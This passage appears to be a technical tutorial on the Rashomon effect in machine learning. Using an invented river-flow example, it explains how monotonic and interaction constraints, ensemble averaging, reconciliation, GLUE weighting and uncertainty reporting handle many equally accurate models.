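Here r and r′ are two amounts of rain, and s is all the other inputs, which stay the same. XGBoost's documentation page *Monotonic Constraints* gives this definition and the reverse one for a decreasing constraint. The modeller turns on either constraint with one setting per input.

The software enforces the rule as it grows each tree. Suppose a split on rainfall would give the low-rain branch a value of −0.2 and the high-rain branch a value of 0.4. The values rise with rainfall, so the software accepts the split. If the values were reversed, it would reject the split, even if no other split reduced the error as much.

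Later splits can undo the order, so checking each split separately is not enough. Suppose the tree next divides both branches by soil moisture. On wet soil, the low-rain leaf would have a value of 0.3 and the high-rain leaf 0.2, so more rain would lower the prediction. To prevent this, the software uses the midpoint of the two original values, (−0.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.1, as a bound. Leaves under the low-rain branch can be at most 0.1, and those under the high-rain branch must be at least 0.1. The software therefore reduces the low-rain leaf on wet soil from 0.3 to 0.1.

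*DISSOLVR* (2026), a study of solubility prediction, proves that a sum of monotone trees is monotone as long as the learning rates are not negative. Since every tree obeys the monotonicity constraint, the whole model does too.

The midpoint bound is stricter than it needs to be. *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* (Auguste, Smirnov and Malory, 2020) gives an example in which predictions may only rise from left to right. The first split gives 0.3 on the left and 0.6 on the right. The second divides the right side into an upper part at 0.5 and a lower part at 0.8. Some points at the lower left have a true value of 0.7, which the constraint allows because the lower right is at 0.8. The midpoint bound, which the boosting library LightGBM used at the time, caps these points at 0.45. A looser bound caps them at 0.5, and a slower method that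 tracks the bounds for each part of the tree gives the correct 0.7.

On census data, their best method had up to 1% less loss than LightGBM's early in training, but only about 0.1% less at the best point, so the enforcement rule made little difference to the final score. It can matter more in other settings. According to XGBoost's documentation, its faster tree-building methods consider few candidate splits, and a constraint may eliminate all of them and leave the trees needlessly shallow. Even a correct constraint may therefore lower the score because of how the software applies it.

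### Interaction constraints and limits on the search

An interaction constraint specifies which inputs can appear together on one path through a tree. If rainfall and soil moisture cannot share a path, the model becomes a sum of separate effects, and a given increase in rain adds the same amount of flow on dry soil as on wet.

Forbidding interactions between rainfall and soil wetness can remove a great deal of disagreement between models. In an invented record, flow is 200 cubic metres per second when a storm falls on wet soil, 60 on calm days with wet soil, and 20 on calm days with dry soil. No storm has fallen on dry soil. A tree that splits first on rainfall can predict 200 for such a storm, and one that splits first on soil wetness can predict 20, though both fit the record exactly. With the interaction constraint, every model that fits the record exactly must predict 200 + 20 − 60 =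 160.

The models now make the same prediction only because the constraint forces them to. If dry soil soaks up most of the rain and the true flow is 80, they are all wrong by the same amount.

Some limits on hyperparameters encode similar assumptions. Trees with a depth of one use a single input each, so they rule out all interactions, while trees with a depth of two allow interactions between at most two inputs. Other limits only narrow the search. An engineer who restricts the learning rate to between 0.05 and 0.1 will find fewer tied models, but has learned nothing about the river that would justify rejecting the others. It is sensible to exclude settings so extreme that the model barely learns, but this removes poor models rather than tied ones.

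### The effect on scores and on disagreement

*What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) compares boosted models with and without monotone constraints on five public credit datasets, using three software libraries. The constraints lowered AUC by between effectively zero and about 2.9%, and the drop was often near zero on large datasets. Calibration, which is how well predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, changed less consistently.

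Few experiments on boosted trees measure both this drawback and the change in disagreement among tied models. If the class of models and the cut-off for a tie stay the same, a constraint can only remove models from the Rashomon set, so the range of predictions for any case cannot widen. The average disagreement between pairs can still rise, for instance if the constraint removes most of a large group of near-identical models.

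However, adding a constraint often moves the cut-off. Suppose the best unconstrained river model has an error of 12.0 and the tolerance is 0.2, so the cut-off is 12.2. If the best constrained model has an error of 12.1 and the engineer measures the tolerance from there, the cut-off becomes 12.3. A constrained model with an error of 12.25 now counts as tied, although it was outside the original set.

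An engineer can measure how a constraint affects the number of acceptable models and the range of their predictions by training the same 200 configurations with and without it, then applying the same cut-off to all 400 models. Suppose 120 unconstrained models pass, and their predictions for a storm on dry soil range from 60 to 160. If 110 constrained models pass and their predictions range from 65 to 155, the constraint has only slightly reduced the number of passing models and their disagreement. If those 110 models' predictions instead range from 130 to 155, the constraint has removed most of the disagreement.

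Retraining with the constraint works better than filtering the existing tuning log. An unconstrained boosted model sums hundreds of step functions, and a few small steps in the wrong direction are enough to fail a strict check, even if the overall trend is right.

### Falling trees

The closest experiment is in *Falling Trees* (Babbar, Boner and colleagues, 2026), which developed single classification trees that pick out the highest-risk cases first, so that a doctor can identify the most endangered patients after a few questions. When one answer to a question leads to a leaf and the other to more questions, the leaf's risk must be at least as high as that of every leaf further down. This constrains the order of the leaves, unlike a monotone constraint, which restricts the direction of an input's effect.

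Their algorithm lists every near-best falling tree and uses the constraint to shorten the search. Suppose the last leaf above a candidate split has a risk of 40%, and the split would create a group with a risk of 50%. However the tree divides that group, at least one of the resulting leaves must have a risk of 50% or more, which breaks the constraint because it exceeds 40%. The algorithm can therefore reject the split without exploring the branches below it.

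Babbar and colleagues ran the algorithm with and without the constraint on 21 datasets, using five training and test splits for each. In both versions, a tree qualified if its penalized training error was within 1% of the best falling tree's. The table gives averages over the splits for six of the datasets.

| Dataset | Trees with constraint | Trees without | Test error with constraint | Test error without |
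|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 1,248 | 740,000 | 33.1% | 33.1% |
| FICO credit risk | 154 | 810,000 | 29.6% | 29.9% |
| Wine | 530 | 1,100,000 | 28.6% | 29.6% |
| NIJ recidivism | 227 | 12,000 | 30.5% | 30.4% |
| Spambase | 1 | 15,000 | 10.5% | 11.2% |
| Monk 2 | 1 | 3,327 | 44.1% | 41.1% |

The constraint removed more than 98% of the trees on all six datasets, but the average test error barely changed on most of them. On nine of the 21 datasets, every split had only one tree remaining.

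The test errors are similar partly because both versions used a cut-off based on the best falling tree. A comparison with TreeFARMS, which lists sparse trees without the falling constraint, gives a better idea of how much the constraint reduces accuracy, although the two methods penalize complexity differently. Average errors were nearly equal on COMPAS and FICO, but on a mushroom dataset the falling trees were wrong on 3.0% of test cases and the TreeFARMS trees on 0.7%.

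Babbar and colleagues counted trees but did not measure how often their predictions differed. Many of the 810,000 unconstrained FICO trees may make similar predictions, and the 154 falling trees may still disagree. The results also don't carry over directly to boosted models. On data from intensive care patients, four falling trees were 66% to 71% accurate. XGBoost reached 73% on the same yes-or-no inputs and 78% on the original measurements, so a modeller with a tolerance of one percentage point would not consider any of the four trees tied with XGBoost.

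### Adding other observations

Modellers can also reject models that contradict observations they did not use for fitting. In *Characterizing and reducing equifinality by constraining a distributed catchment model*, Kelleher, McGlynn and Wagener (2017) did this with a process-based model of Stringer Creek, a small mountain catchment in Montana. The model divides the land into ten-metre squares and simulates snow, soil water, groundwater and streamflow. The researchers drew 10,000 random sets of values for its 53 parameters and applied 11 checks in sequence, then a twelfth based on expert knowledge.

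| Check | Parameter sets left |
|---|---|
| Start | 10,000 |
| Plausible runoff and aridity for the region | 7,383 |
| Plausible evaporation and average water table for the catchment | 3,574 |
| Good overall fit to streamflow and snow records | 2,189 |
| Total runoff and variability of flow close to observations | 877 |
| Peak flow within 35% of the observed peak | 28 |
| Peak within 12 days of the observed date | 26 |
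| Snow volume within 20% of observations | 9 |
| Expected groundwater pattern | 4 |

A check is useful only if the remaining models differ on what it measures. Used alone, the check on overall fit to the snow record removed just 489 of the 10,000 sets, because nearly all of them simulated the timing of the snow well. The peak-flow check alone removed 9,374. The snow-volume check, applied near the end, still cut the remaining sets from 26 to nine.

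Those nine sets fitted the streamflow reasonably well but disagreed about groundwater. During snowmelt, their predicted water tables differed by more than 20 centimetres across over 64% of the catchment, in soil only a metre deep. Kelleher and colleagues chose among the sets using field researchers' views rather than well measurements. The field researchers thought the water table should reach the surface in very few places, and Kelleher and colleagues judged that four of the nine sets matched this. One of the rejected sets predicted a water table near the surface across 24% of the catchment throughout the snowmelt.

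All nine sets also predicted too much snow and a peak flow that was too low and too early. Kelleher and colleagues suspect that errors in the weather data may explain the excess snow, in which case choosing different parameters would not correct it. An engineer who trusted the predictions because all nine sets agreed would underestimate the flood.

The final count of four acceptable sets is probably too low. Kelleher and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 samples cannot cover a 53-dimensional space, and many parameters still had wide ranges among the nine sets.

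A boosted model of streamflow allows fewer of these checks because it has no internal groundwater level or snowpack to compare with measurements. The engineer can still check quantities calculated from its predictions, such as the share of rainfall that leaves as streamflow over several years or the timing of the annual peak.

### Choosing the smallest network whose function has settled

Researchers can also narrow the choice by comparing what different configurations have learned and keeping the simplest one whose result no longer changes as the model grows. Lavery, Cochrane and colleagues (2026) tested this on simulated populations of spreading cells in *Hyperparameter selection for equation learning with biologically-informed neural networks*. The modeller supplies the general form of an equation, one network learns the cell density, and smaller networks learn how diffusion and growth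 depend on that density. No one observes those two functions in a real experiment, so a validation score cannot test them directly.

Lavery and colleagues tested diffusion networks with two, four and eight units per layer. They also varied the patience, which is how long training continues without enough improvement. The differences in validation loss between widths were too small, compared with the variation between data splits, to tell the widths apart. They then overlaid the learned diffusion curves. The smallest configuration at which the curves had settled for all three test equations had two units per layer and a patience of 3,000 training passes. More patience kept lowering the validation loss but no longer changed the curves noticeably.

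The data were generated from known equations, so the result could be checked. In the tests without noise, the learned functions were within 5% of the true ones.

The choice of width was less clear when Lavery and colleagues added 5% noise and a second spatial dimension. Widths of four and eight gave similar functions, but two and sixteen each gave clearly different ones. They chose four because it was the smallest width whose functions agreed with those of the next width tested. That rule doesn't justify giving the agreement between four and eight more weight than the change at sixteen.

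Agreement may also have been easier to reach here than in most simulations, because the equation's form was correct and the training penalized diffusion curves that fell with density and growth curves that rose with it. These penalties are soft monotone constraints, since violations are still possible but add to the training loss.

Another test is a direct example of equifinality. Lavery and colleagues gave the equation 100 times as much weight as the data. The separate errors in fitting the data and the equation eventually came close to those under lower weights, but the learned diffusion function was the least accurate. They plotted the errors against density and traced the problem to low densities, where the network consistently predicted too many cells.

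The study did not include tree ensembles. An engineer could try the same approach by plotting the rainfall curves of boosted models with tree depths of two, three, four and six, and choosing the smallest depth beyond which the curves barely change. The engineer should compare the curves only where the record has enough data, as Lavery and colleagues did by shading the density ranges with few observations.

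### Many good models as an advantage

Rudin and colleagues argue in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* that equifinality is mainly an opportunity. If thousands of models score about equally well, some probably also meet other requirements, such as being simple, fair or monotone, and the user can choose one of those with little or no loss of accuracy.

A geometric argument shows why a large Rashomon set can be expected to contain simple models. Suppose every complicated model has a simple one within a distance δ that makes similar predictions. If the Rashomon set has room for four non-overlapping balls of radius δ, each ball contains a simple model, so the set contains at least four. A larger set has room for more balls, which raises the minimum number of simple models it must contain.

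A single tree with seven leaves classified about 72% of test cases correctly on the FICO credit data, the same as boosted trees. The models that scored well also relied on different inputs. Shuffling an external risk score raised the loss of boosted trees by 18% and of logistic regression by 2%. Shuffling a measure of how much of their available credit people had used raised the losses by 3% and 23%. A lender with a good reason to avoid one of these inputs therefore has other models to choose from. Rudin later claimed that very sparse models perform about as well as complicated ones on most tabular problems with noisy outcomes.

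Normally, a hydrologist who notices an implausible prediction has to turn the objection into a constraint and train again. With a complete list of good models, a program can search the list for those that satisfy the new constraint, even if no one thought of it beforehand. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that finding every good model takes much more computation than finding one. Their methods cover sparse trees, additive models and scoring systems, so users of boosted trees usually have to retrain.

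The advantage also depends on noise. Rudin and colleagues note that the Rashomon set can be very small when a complicated function determines the outcome exactly. This applies to surrogates for deterministic simulators, so a simple or constrained model will probably lose more accuracy when replacing such a simulator than when predicting measured river flows.

A lender's requirements may come from law or policy, and the lender can use any accurate model that meets them. A constraint in a simulation must also be true of the process being simulated.

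### Wrong constraints and correlated inputs

XGBoost illustrates its constraints with data from a known formula:

y = 5x₁ + sin(10πx₁) − 5x₂ − cos(10πx₂) + noise

As x₁ goes from 0 to 1, y rises by 5 overall but falls by about 1.5 in each of five dips. The unconstrained model reproduces the dips. A model constrained to increase with x₁ and decrease with x₂ follows the trends but misses the dips, even though they are real. *Monotonic Constraints*, from a different software library, scikit-learn, describes a similar model as properly following the general trend, but notes that some of the variations it ignores are not random.

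The noise in the XGBoost example is tiny, so a test score would show the mistake. With noisier data, the two models could score about the same, and a modeller who trusted the constraint would discard the better one. A constraint on temperature in a river model is a likely example. Warm weather raises the flow in spring by melting snow and lowers it in summer by drying the soil, so a constraint that flow can only rise or only fall with temperature would be wrong for part of the year.

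Even a correct constraint may leave the most important ambiguity in place. In the earlier invented example, rainfall and soil moisture have a correlation of 0.9, and each has a true weight of 0.5. Among models whose two weights add up to 1, a tolerance of 0.1 allows the weight on rainfall to be anywhere from −0.21 to 1.21. Requiring flow to rise with both inputs narrows this range to between 0 and 1.

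On a day with rainfall three standard deviations above its mean and soil moisture two below, the true value is 0.5. The tied models' predictions range from −3.0 to 4.0 without the constraint and from −2 to 3 with it. A model that uses only rainfall and one that uses only soil moisture both satisfy the constraint, yet their predictions for that day are five standard deviations of rainfall apart. With a tolerance of 0.05, the tied models' weights already lie between 0 and 1, so the constraint rules out none of them.

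## Combining the remaining models and reporting their spread

After applying the stress tests and constraints, the engineer may still have several river models with tied scores, some predicting 150 cubic metres per second for a storm on dry soil and others 70. The engineer can keep one model, average them, correct them where they conflict, or leave disputed cases to a person. Whichever option they choose, readers of the results need to know how far the models disagreed.

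### Keeping one model

To keep one model, the engineer picks a second criterion, such as the error on flood peaks or the number of trees, and takes the tied model that does best on it. They should state the criterion before seeing how the models score on it. Choosing at random can do harm. For example, Singh and Castillo cite evidence that when predicting reoffending, a randomly chosen tied model may discriminate significantly more than the least discriminatory one.

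A single model takes little compute to run and is easy to explain, but it doesn't show how much the remaining models disagree. A forecaster who sees only the prediction of 150 doesn't know that an equally good model predicted 70.

The engineer could instead release a few models that differ. Hsu and du Pin Calmon give an algorithm that selects a small subset of models capturing most of the variation in predicted probabilities. Li, Barnard and Deng (2026), in *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability*, want a sampler to return a small set of models whose explanations differ. However, each extra model gives an attacker more information about the training data, according to *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. This risk matters more for private data, such as patient records, than for river gauge readings.

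### Averaging the models

For a numerical outcome y, the squared error of an average is

(f̄ − y)² = mean (f_k − y)² − mean (f_k − f̄)²

Here f_k is the prediction of model k and f̄ is the average prediction. Suppose the storm on dry soil produces a flow of 140. The two models' squared errors are 100 and 4,900, which average 2,500. Their average prediction is 110, with a squared error of 900. The difference between 2,500 and 900 is 1,600, which is the spread of the two predictions, measured as their average squared distance from 110.

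The average is therefore never worse than its members are on average, and the gain is largest where they disagree most. It can still be much worse than the best member, as it is here. It may also describe a mechanism that no member uses, just as the averaged gene panels matched no single regression.

An average also depends on which configurations the modeller sampled, which is partly a matter of chance. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate point out in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* that two small ensembles from the same Rashomon set can label the same case differently. Suppose the tied models' flood probabilities for one day average 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The average of five randomly chosen models would fall below 0.5 about a third of the time, and the average of 30 about one time in seven.

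Adding models reduces this sampling error but doesn't correct for the effect of the search ranges. Suppose 200 tied models fall into groups of 150, 40 and 10 that predict flows of 150, 70 and 100. Their average is about 132. If different search ranges had produced groups of 40, 150 and 10 instead, the average would be about 88, and a forecaster who issues warnings above 100 would not issue one.

Averaging one model from each group gives 107 in both cases, though the result still depends on which groups the search found. Bensmail first asks whether averaging is warranted. If the models form distinct groups, reporting each group's prediction is more informative than reporting a value between them.

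### Correcting models where they conflict

*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, January 2026) proposes three procedures that change the models' predictions instead of just combining them. All three are for yes-or-no outcomes and use validation data.

Outlier correction changes labels that strongly contradict the models' average prediction. In the training set, the modeller flips these labels and retrains the models. In the validation set, the modeller replaces them with the average prediction. This makes sense if the labels are wrong, but in a flood record, a case that every model gets wrong may be an unusual storm that shows what all the models lack.

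Local patching corrects one model at a time. For each new case, it finds similar validation cases and computes the model's residuals there. Suppose the residuals on five similar days are 0.3, 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2. Four of the five are positive, so if the procedure requires a 70% majority, it adds the average of those four, 0.25, to the new prediction. It keeps the patch only if the same shift does not increase the squared error on the five days.

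Pairwise reconciliation starts with the two models that disagree most. It collects the validation cases on which one model's probability exceeds the other's by more than a set amount, and corrects whichever model has the larger squared error there. The correction is

z = λ(ȳ − f̄_k) + (1 − λ)(c̄ − f̄_k)

where f̄_k is that model's average prediction on those cases, ȳ is the share of positive outcomes, c̄ is the average prediction of all the original models, and λ sets the balance between accuracy and agreement. Suppose model A averages 0.70 on the disputed days, floods occurred on 35% of them, and all the models together average 0.45. With λ = 0.5, the correction is 0.5 × (−0.35) + 0.5 × (−0.25) = −0.30.

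If this lowers A's squared error on those days by enough, the procedure also subtracts 0.30 from A's prediction on new days when A exceeds the same rival by the set amount. It then repeats this with other pairs of models until the models nearly agree or no correction helps.

Haghighat and colleagues tested the procedures on four datasets, using the 25 best models for each from a mix of forests, boosted trees, logistic regressions and neural networks. The table shows percentage changes relative to plain averaging. Disagreement is the share of cases on which two models' probabilities differ by more than 0.05, averaged over all pairs.

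| Method | Accuracy, Adult | Accuracy, COMPAS | Accuracy, Mobility | Accuracy, Travel | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random model for each case | −0.95% | −3.29% | −1.17% | −4.16% | unchanged |
| Best single model | +0.37% | +0.43% | −0.06% | +2.61% | unchanged |
| Local patching | −0.49% | −1.82% | −0.80% | −4.19% | 19–40% lower |
| Pairwise reconciliation | +0.28% | −0.73% | +0.99% | +2.58% | 91–99.8% lower |
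| Outlier correction and reconciliation | +0.32% | +0.26% | +0.88% | +2.36% | 57–67% lower |
| All three | +0.25% | −0.74% | +0.91% | +2.42% | 88–99% lower |

Reconciliation removed nearly all the disagreement with little loss of accuracy, but some of these models were probably less accurate than others to begin with. Choosing a random model for each case is, on average, as accurate as using a typical member. On the Travel data, the best single model was therefore about 7% more accurate than the typical one, and slightly more accurate than reconciliation. Reconciliation may have mostly been correcting weaker models there.

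Patching alone lowered accuracy on all four datasets. Haghighat and colleagues suspect that five neighbours were too few. Another possible cause is that the patch averages only the residuals in the majority direction. In the example above, it adds 0.25 although the average of all five residuals is 0.16.

They credit patching with bringing predictions closer to the outcomes of similar cases, but they measure closeness by absolute error, which is lower for extreme probabilities. If floods occurred on 70% of similar days, a prediction of 0.7 has an average absolute error of 0.42, while a prediction of 1 has an average of 0.30. By this measure, a simple majority vote improved predictions more than patching did on every dataset.

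Reconciliation pulls the models towards a common average, so their agreement afterwards is not evidence that they are right. It also cannot correct a mistake that they all share. For a storm on dry soil, it might apply a correction learned on quite different days, and a correction that applies only on days when the models disagree can break a monotone constraint. An engineer who uses reconciliation should therefore report how much the models disagreed beforehand and check the constraints again afterwards.

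### Withholding disputed predictions

The engineer can also let the models decide the clear cases and send the others to a forecaster. Banerjee and colleagues (September 2026) propose a score for this:

score = |average probability − 0.5| − average change under small nudges

The first term is the ensemble margin, the distance between the models' average prediction and the decision threshold. The second is the local variability, which the software measures by making many slightly altered copies of the case and averaging how much each model's prediction changes. An expert reviews every case whose score falls below a chosen cut-off.

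In the earlier example of four flood models and ten days, the average probabilities on days 1, 4 and 8 are 0.93, 0.55 and 0.29. If nudging changes the predictions by 0.03 on average, the scores are about 0.40, 0.02 and 0.18. With a cut-off of 0.20, the forecaster reviews days 3 to 8, six of the ten days. The average of the four models gives the right warning on every day, so the reviews catch no errors here.

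Banerjee and colleagues tested the score on fine-tuned language models, including some that classified tabular data written out as text. For each task, they collected 100 models that differed only in their random seed and had error rates within three percentage points of the best. On the task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, about 40% of a single model's errors went unreviewed. The share fell to about 25% when three models were averaged and to about 15% when all 100 were. Adding the first two models produced more than half of the improvement, and using more than about ten made little further difference.

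They chose the highest cut-off that kept the share of reviewed cases within 15 percentage points of the error rate. The 100-model average was wrong on about 17% of the sentence pairs, so experts could review up to about 32% of them.

The score doesn't directly measure how far the models disagree. On day 8, the four probabilities range from 0.15 to 0.55, but four models that all predicted 0.29 would have the same margin. Nudging is also harder to apply to tree ensembles, whose stepped predictions often don't change when an input moves slightly. A reasonable nudge for the river models would be about as large as the measurement error in the rainfall.

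A simpler rule for flow predictions is to refer a case to the forecaster whenever the tied models' range includes the warning level. With a warning level of 100, this rule would refer the storm on dry soil. Neither rule catches errors that all the models share, such as tree ensembles' underestimates of extreme storms.

### Response curves with bands

Users may also want to know how much the effect of an input varies among the tied models. Cavus, van Rijn and Biecek introduced a method for showing this in *Beyond the Single-Best Model* and extended it in *Quantifying Model Uncertainty with AutoML and Rashomon Partial Dependence Profiles* (2026). They calculate each tied model's partial dependence curve and average the curves. To draw a band, they repeatedly resample the models with replacement and average their curves. The band covers the middle 95% of these averages at each value of the input.

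They tested the method on simulated data with known curves, using three formulas and three noise levels. For numerical outcomes, the averaged curve was closer to the true curve than the best model's curve in all nine settings, with a median distance of 0.150 compared with 0.218. For yes-or-no outcomes, the median distance was 0.042 for the averaged curve and 0.052 for the best model's.

On real forest fire data, the best model's curve fell slightly with increasing temperature, while the averaged curve clearly rose. Only 30% of the best model's curve lay inside the band.

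The band shows how precisely the modeller knows the average curve, not how far the models differ. Suppose that at 60 millimetres of rain, five of ten tied models predict a flow of 100 and the other five predict 60. The band runs from 68 to 92 and contains none of the predictions. With 50 models of each kind, it shrinks to between 76 and 84, although the predictions are as far apart as before.

This also affects one of the main findings in *Beyond the Single-Best Model*. On datasets where a larger share of the models tied, the band tended to contain less of the best model's curve (a rank correlation of −0.53). The method itself produces some of this trend. With two or three tied models, more than 2.5% of the resamples consist of one model repeated, so the band stretches from the lowest curve to the highest and must contain nearly all of the best model's curve. The band narrows as the number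 of tied models increases.

Plotting every curve avoids the problem. Kobylińska and colleagues do this and highlight the three most distinct curves in colour. *Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms* (2026) also compares the curves of all the tied models, and treats agreement as strong evidence that an effect belongs to the phenomenon. Agreement is weaker evidence than that, because tied models can all rely on the same proxy.

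Bands drawn day by day can also hide differences between whole forecasts, a problem that *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) examines for time series. Suppose one model predicts flows of 150 on Monday and 50 on Tuesday, and another predicts 50 and 150. The band runs from 50 to 150 on both days, and both models predict a two-day total of 200. If one model instead predicts 50 on both days and the other predicts 150 on both days, the band is the same but the totals are 100 and 300. An engineer sizing a reservoir should report the range of totals.

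### Keeping only unanimous statements

In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) propose a stricter way to report what the models rely on. They keep a statement such as "rainfall contributed more than temperature" only if every model in the Rashomon set supports it. The result is a partial order, in which some pairs of inputs have no ranking.

In their introductory example, the outcome depends on inputs x₁ and x₂ in the same way, less on x₃, and not at all on x₄. They trained five neural networks and explained one prediction with SHAP. Four networks ranked x₂ above x₁, and x₂ also appeared more important in the average of all five, with a contribution of 4.65 against 3.90 for x₁. The fifth network, which had the second-lowest test error, ranked x₁ above x₂. The partial order leaves x₁ and x₂ unranked but places both above x₃, and x₃ above x₄.

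Laberge and colleagues prove that two earlier averaging methods also produce every ranking in the partial order. Their method therefore omits doubtful rankings without adding any that contradict those methods. It applies to random forests, additive models and a kernel method.

A single model that contradicts a statement is enough to remove it, so a wide tolerance may leave almost nothing to report. An engineer who has only a sample of the tied boosted models should say "all the models we found agree", since a wider search might find an exception.

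### Rerunning the study under every defensible choice

Hyperparameters are only some of the choices behind a result. The engineer also decides how to fill gaps in the rainfall record, which years to hold out and which loss to use. A multiverse analysis reruns the study under every defensible combination of these choices. For example, two ways to fill gaps, three choices of held-out years, two losses and five tree depths give 60 analyses.

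*Adapting Multiverse Analysis for Prediction* (2026) applies the idea to predictions for individual people, with reoffending as its case study. Its specification curve sorts the predictions for one person from lowest to highest and shows which choices produced each. A regression tree then identifies the choices responsible for most of the variation. For the river, such a tree might show that predictions for dry soil depend mainly on how the engineer filled the gaps, in which case better rainfall data would help more than further tuning.

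Each added choice multiplies the number of runs, and researchers must still decide which choices are defensible. The share of runs that support a conclusion is not the probability that it is true. If 45 of the 60 analyses predict a flood, adding more versions of one method could change that share without any new evidence about the river. Scores from different losses or test years are also not directly comparable, so the 60 models do not form a single Rashomon set.

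### Weighting models with GLUE

Hydrologists report spread with generalized likelihood uncertainty estimation, or GLUE, which Beven and Binley introduced in 1992. The modeller draws many random parameter sets, runs the simulator with each, rejects those that fit poorly, and weights the rest by how well they fit. The weighted predictions at each time step give a median and upper and lower bounds.

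Teweldebrhan, Schuler and colleagues (2020), in *Coupled machine learning and the limits of acceptability approach*, applied a version of GLUE to a process-based model of streamflow. In their scoring rule, a simulated flow scores 1 if it matches the observed flow and 0 if it is off by 25% or more. With an observed flow of 100, a simulated flow of 110 scores 0.6. They add up a model's scores over all time steps, and its weight is

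w_j = S_j / Σ_k S_k

where S_j is the total for parameter set j. Three sets with totals of 60, 30 and 10 have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

To save computation, they ran the simulator 4,000 times and used the results to train random forests and two other kinds of model, which then predicted how well another 95,000 parameter sets would fit. The median flow from the accepted sets was accurate, with an average Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency of 0.83 in the test period.

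One statistical objection to GLUE is that the modeller chooses the scoring rule and the cut-off, and other reasonable choices would give different bounds. Teweldebrhan and colleagues lacked data on the gauge's errors, so they assumed a limit of 25%. Requiring every prediction to fall within the limits would have been too strict, so they lowered the required share until the bounds contained about as many observations as the bounds from an earlier GLUE analysis.

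Another objection is that the weights are not probabilities. Suppose two parameter sets have total scores of 200 and 100 after one year. After ten similar years the totals are 2,000 and 1,000, so the weights are the same despite ten times as much data. A formal likelihood with independent errors would multiply odds of 2 to 1 from each year into odds of 1,024 to 1. Beven responds that real errors are not independent, so the formal calculation can greatly overstate certainty. Even so, 90% GLUE bounds need not contain 90% of the observations, as Teweldebrhan and colleagues acknowledge.

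Weighting by overall score also has little effect on tied boosted models, because their scores are nearly equal. The bounds then depend mostly on how many models of each kind the search happened to collect.

### Why a range is not a confidence interval

If its assumptions hold, the method behind a 95% confidence interval captures the true value of a fixed quantity in 95% of repeated samples. A prediction interval has a similar guarantee for a new outcome, but the range across tied models has none. That range widens when the engineer raises the tolerance or finds more models, and it leaves out noise and any error that all the models share.

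Conformal prediction is one way to build a prediction interval for a single model. The engineer sets aside 99 days, sorts the model's absolute errors on them, and takes the 90th smallest. If that error is 25, the interval is the prediction plus or minus 25. On average, it will contain the true flow at least 90% of the time, provided new days resemble the 99.

On an ordinary day, the tied models might predict between 44 and 47. That range is much narrower than this interval because noise accounts for most of the error. For a storm on dry soil, the range of 70 to 150 is wider than the interval around either prediction. The 90% guarantee doesn't apply to such storms if none of the 99 days had one.

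In *When Does Model Multiplicity Affect Prediction Intervals?*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) study when tied models noticeably widen these intervals. For a form of penalized linear regression, they prove that the critical tolerance is proportional to the noise variance divided by the number of inputs. Allowing for all the tied models barely widens the interval below this tolerance, but above it their disagreement dominates the interval's width. At standard settings, all six real datasets they tested fell below the critical tolerance.

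That is reassuring for typical cases, but it doesn't cover unusual ones such as the storm on dry soil. Nguyen and colleagues also show that finding the exact range is computationally intractable for tree ensembles, and that sampling cannot reliably approximate it. Engineers should therefore describe the range as the spread among the models they found.

### An example report

The report below describes a boosted-tree model that predicts a river's daily flow for flood warnings. All its numbers are invented. Flows and errors are in cubic metres per second, and the warning level is 100.

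| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Configurations tried | 400 random configurations with three seeds each, or 1,200 models; learning rate 0.01 to 0.3 on a log scale, depth 2 to 8, early stopping; flow may never fall as rainfall rises |
| Best average error | 12.0 in four validation years |
| Tolerance | 0.2; before training, the forecasters said that a smaller difference would not affect their choice of model |
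| Number tied | 310 models, including 50 for which the comparison with the best model was inconclusive |
| Number distinct | 4 groups; models in the same group typically differ by less than 3, about as much as retraining with a new seed changes a prediction |
| Prediction, ordinary wet day | 44 to 47; no warning |
| Prediction, heavy storm on wet soil | 165 to 190; warning |
| Prediction, heavy storm on dry soil | 70 to 150; the forecaster decides |
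| Reliance on rainfall (1 means none) | 1.4 to 2.5 |
| Reliance on soil moisture | 1.2 to 2.2 |
| Reliance on temperature | 1.0 to 1.1 |
| Reliance on rainfall and soil moisture, shuffled together | 2.7 to 2.9 |
| Stress test, driest four years held out | Average error 15 to 24 |
| Stress test, days above 80 millimetres of rain held out | Every model too low, by 28 to 41 on average |
| Stress test, three storms on dry soil at a similar river | Average error 18 to 71; smallest for the groups that rely mostly on rainfall, but too few storms to reject the others |
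| Published prediction | Average of one model from each group, always shown with the range |

The engineer withdraws the claim that rainfall matters more than soil moisture, because the tied models rank them differently. The report still says that both matter more than temperature, since every model found ranks them above it. An earlier draft said that draining the fields would lower flood peaks by 5%. The engineer removes that figure because the tied models' estimates run from 5% to 30%, and none of the models was trained on data from a drained catchment. The engineer also stops recommending the model for days with more than 80 millimetres of rain, because all 310 models predict too little flow on those days.
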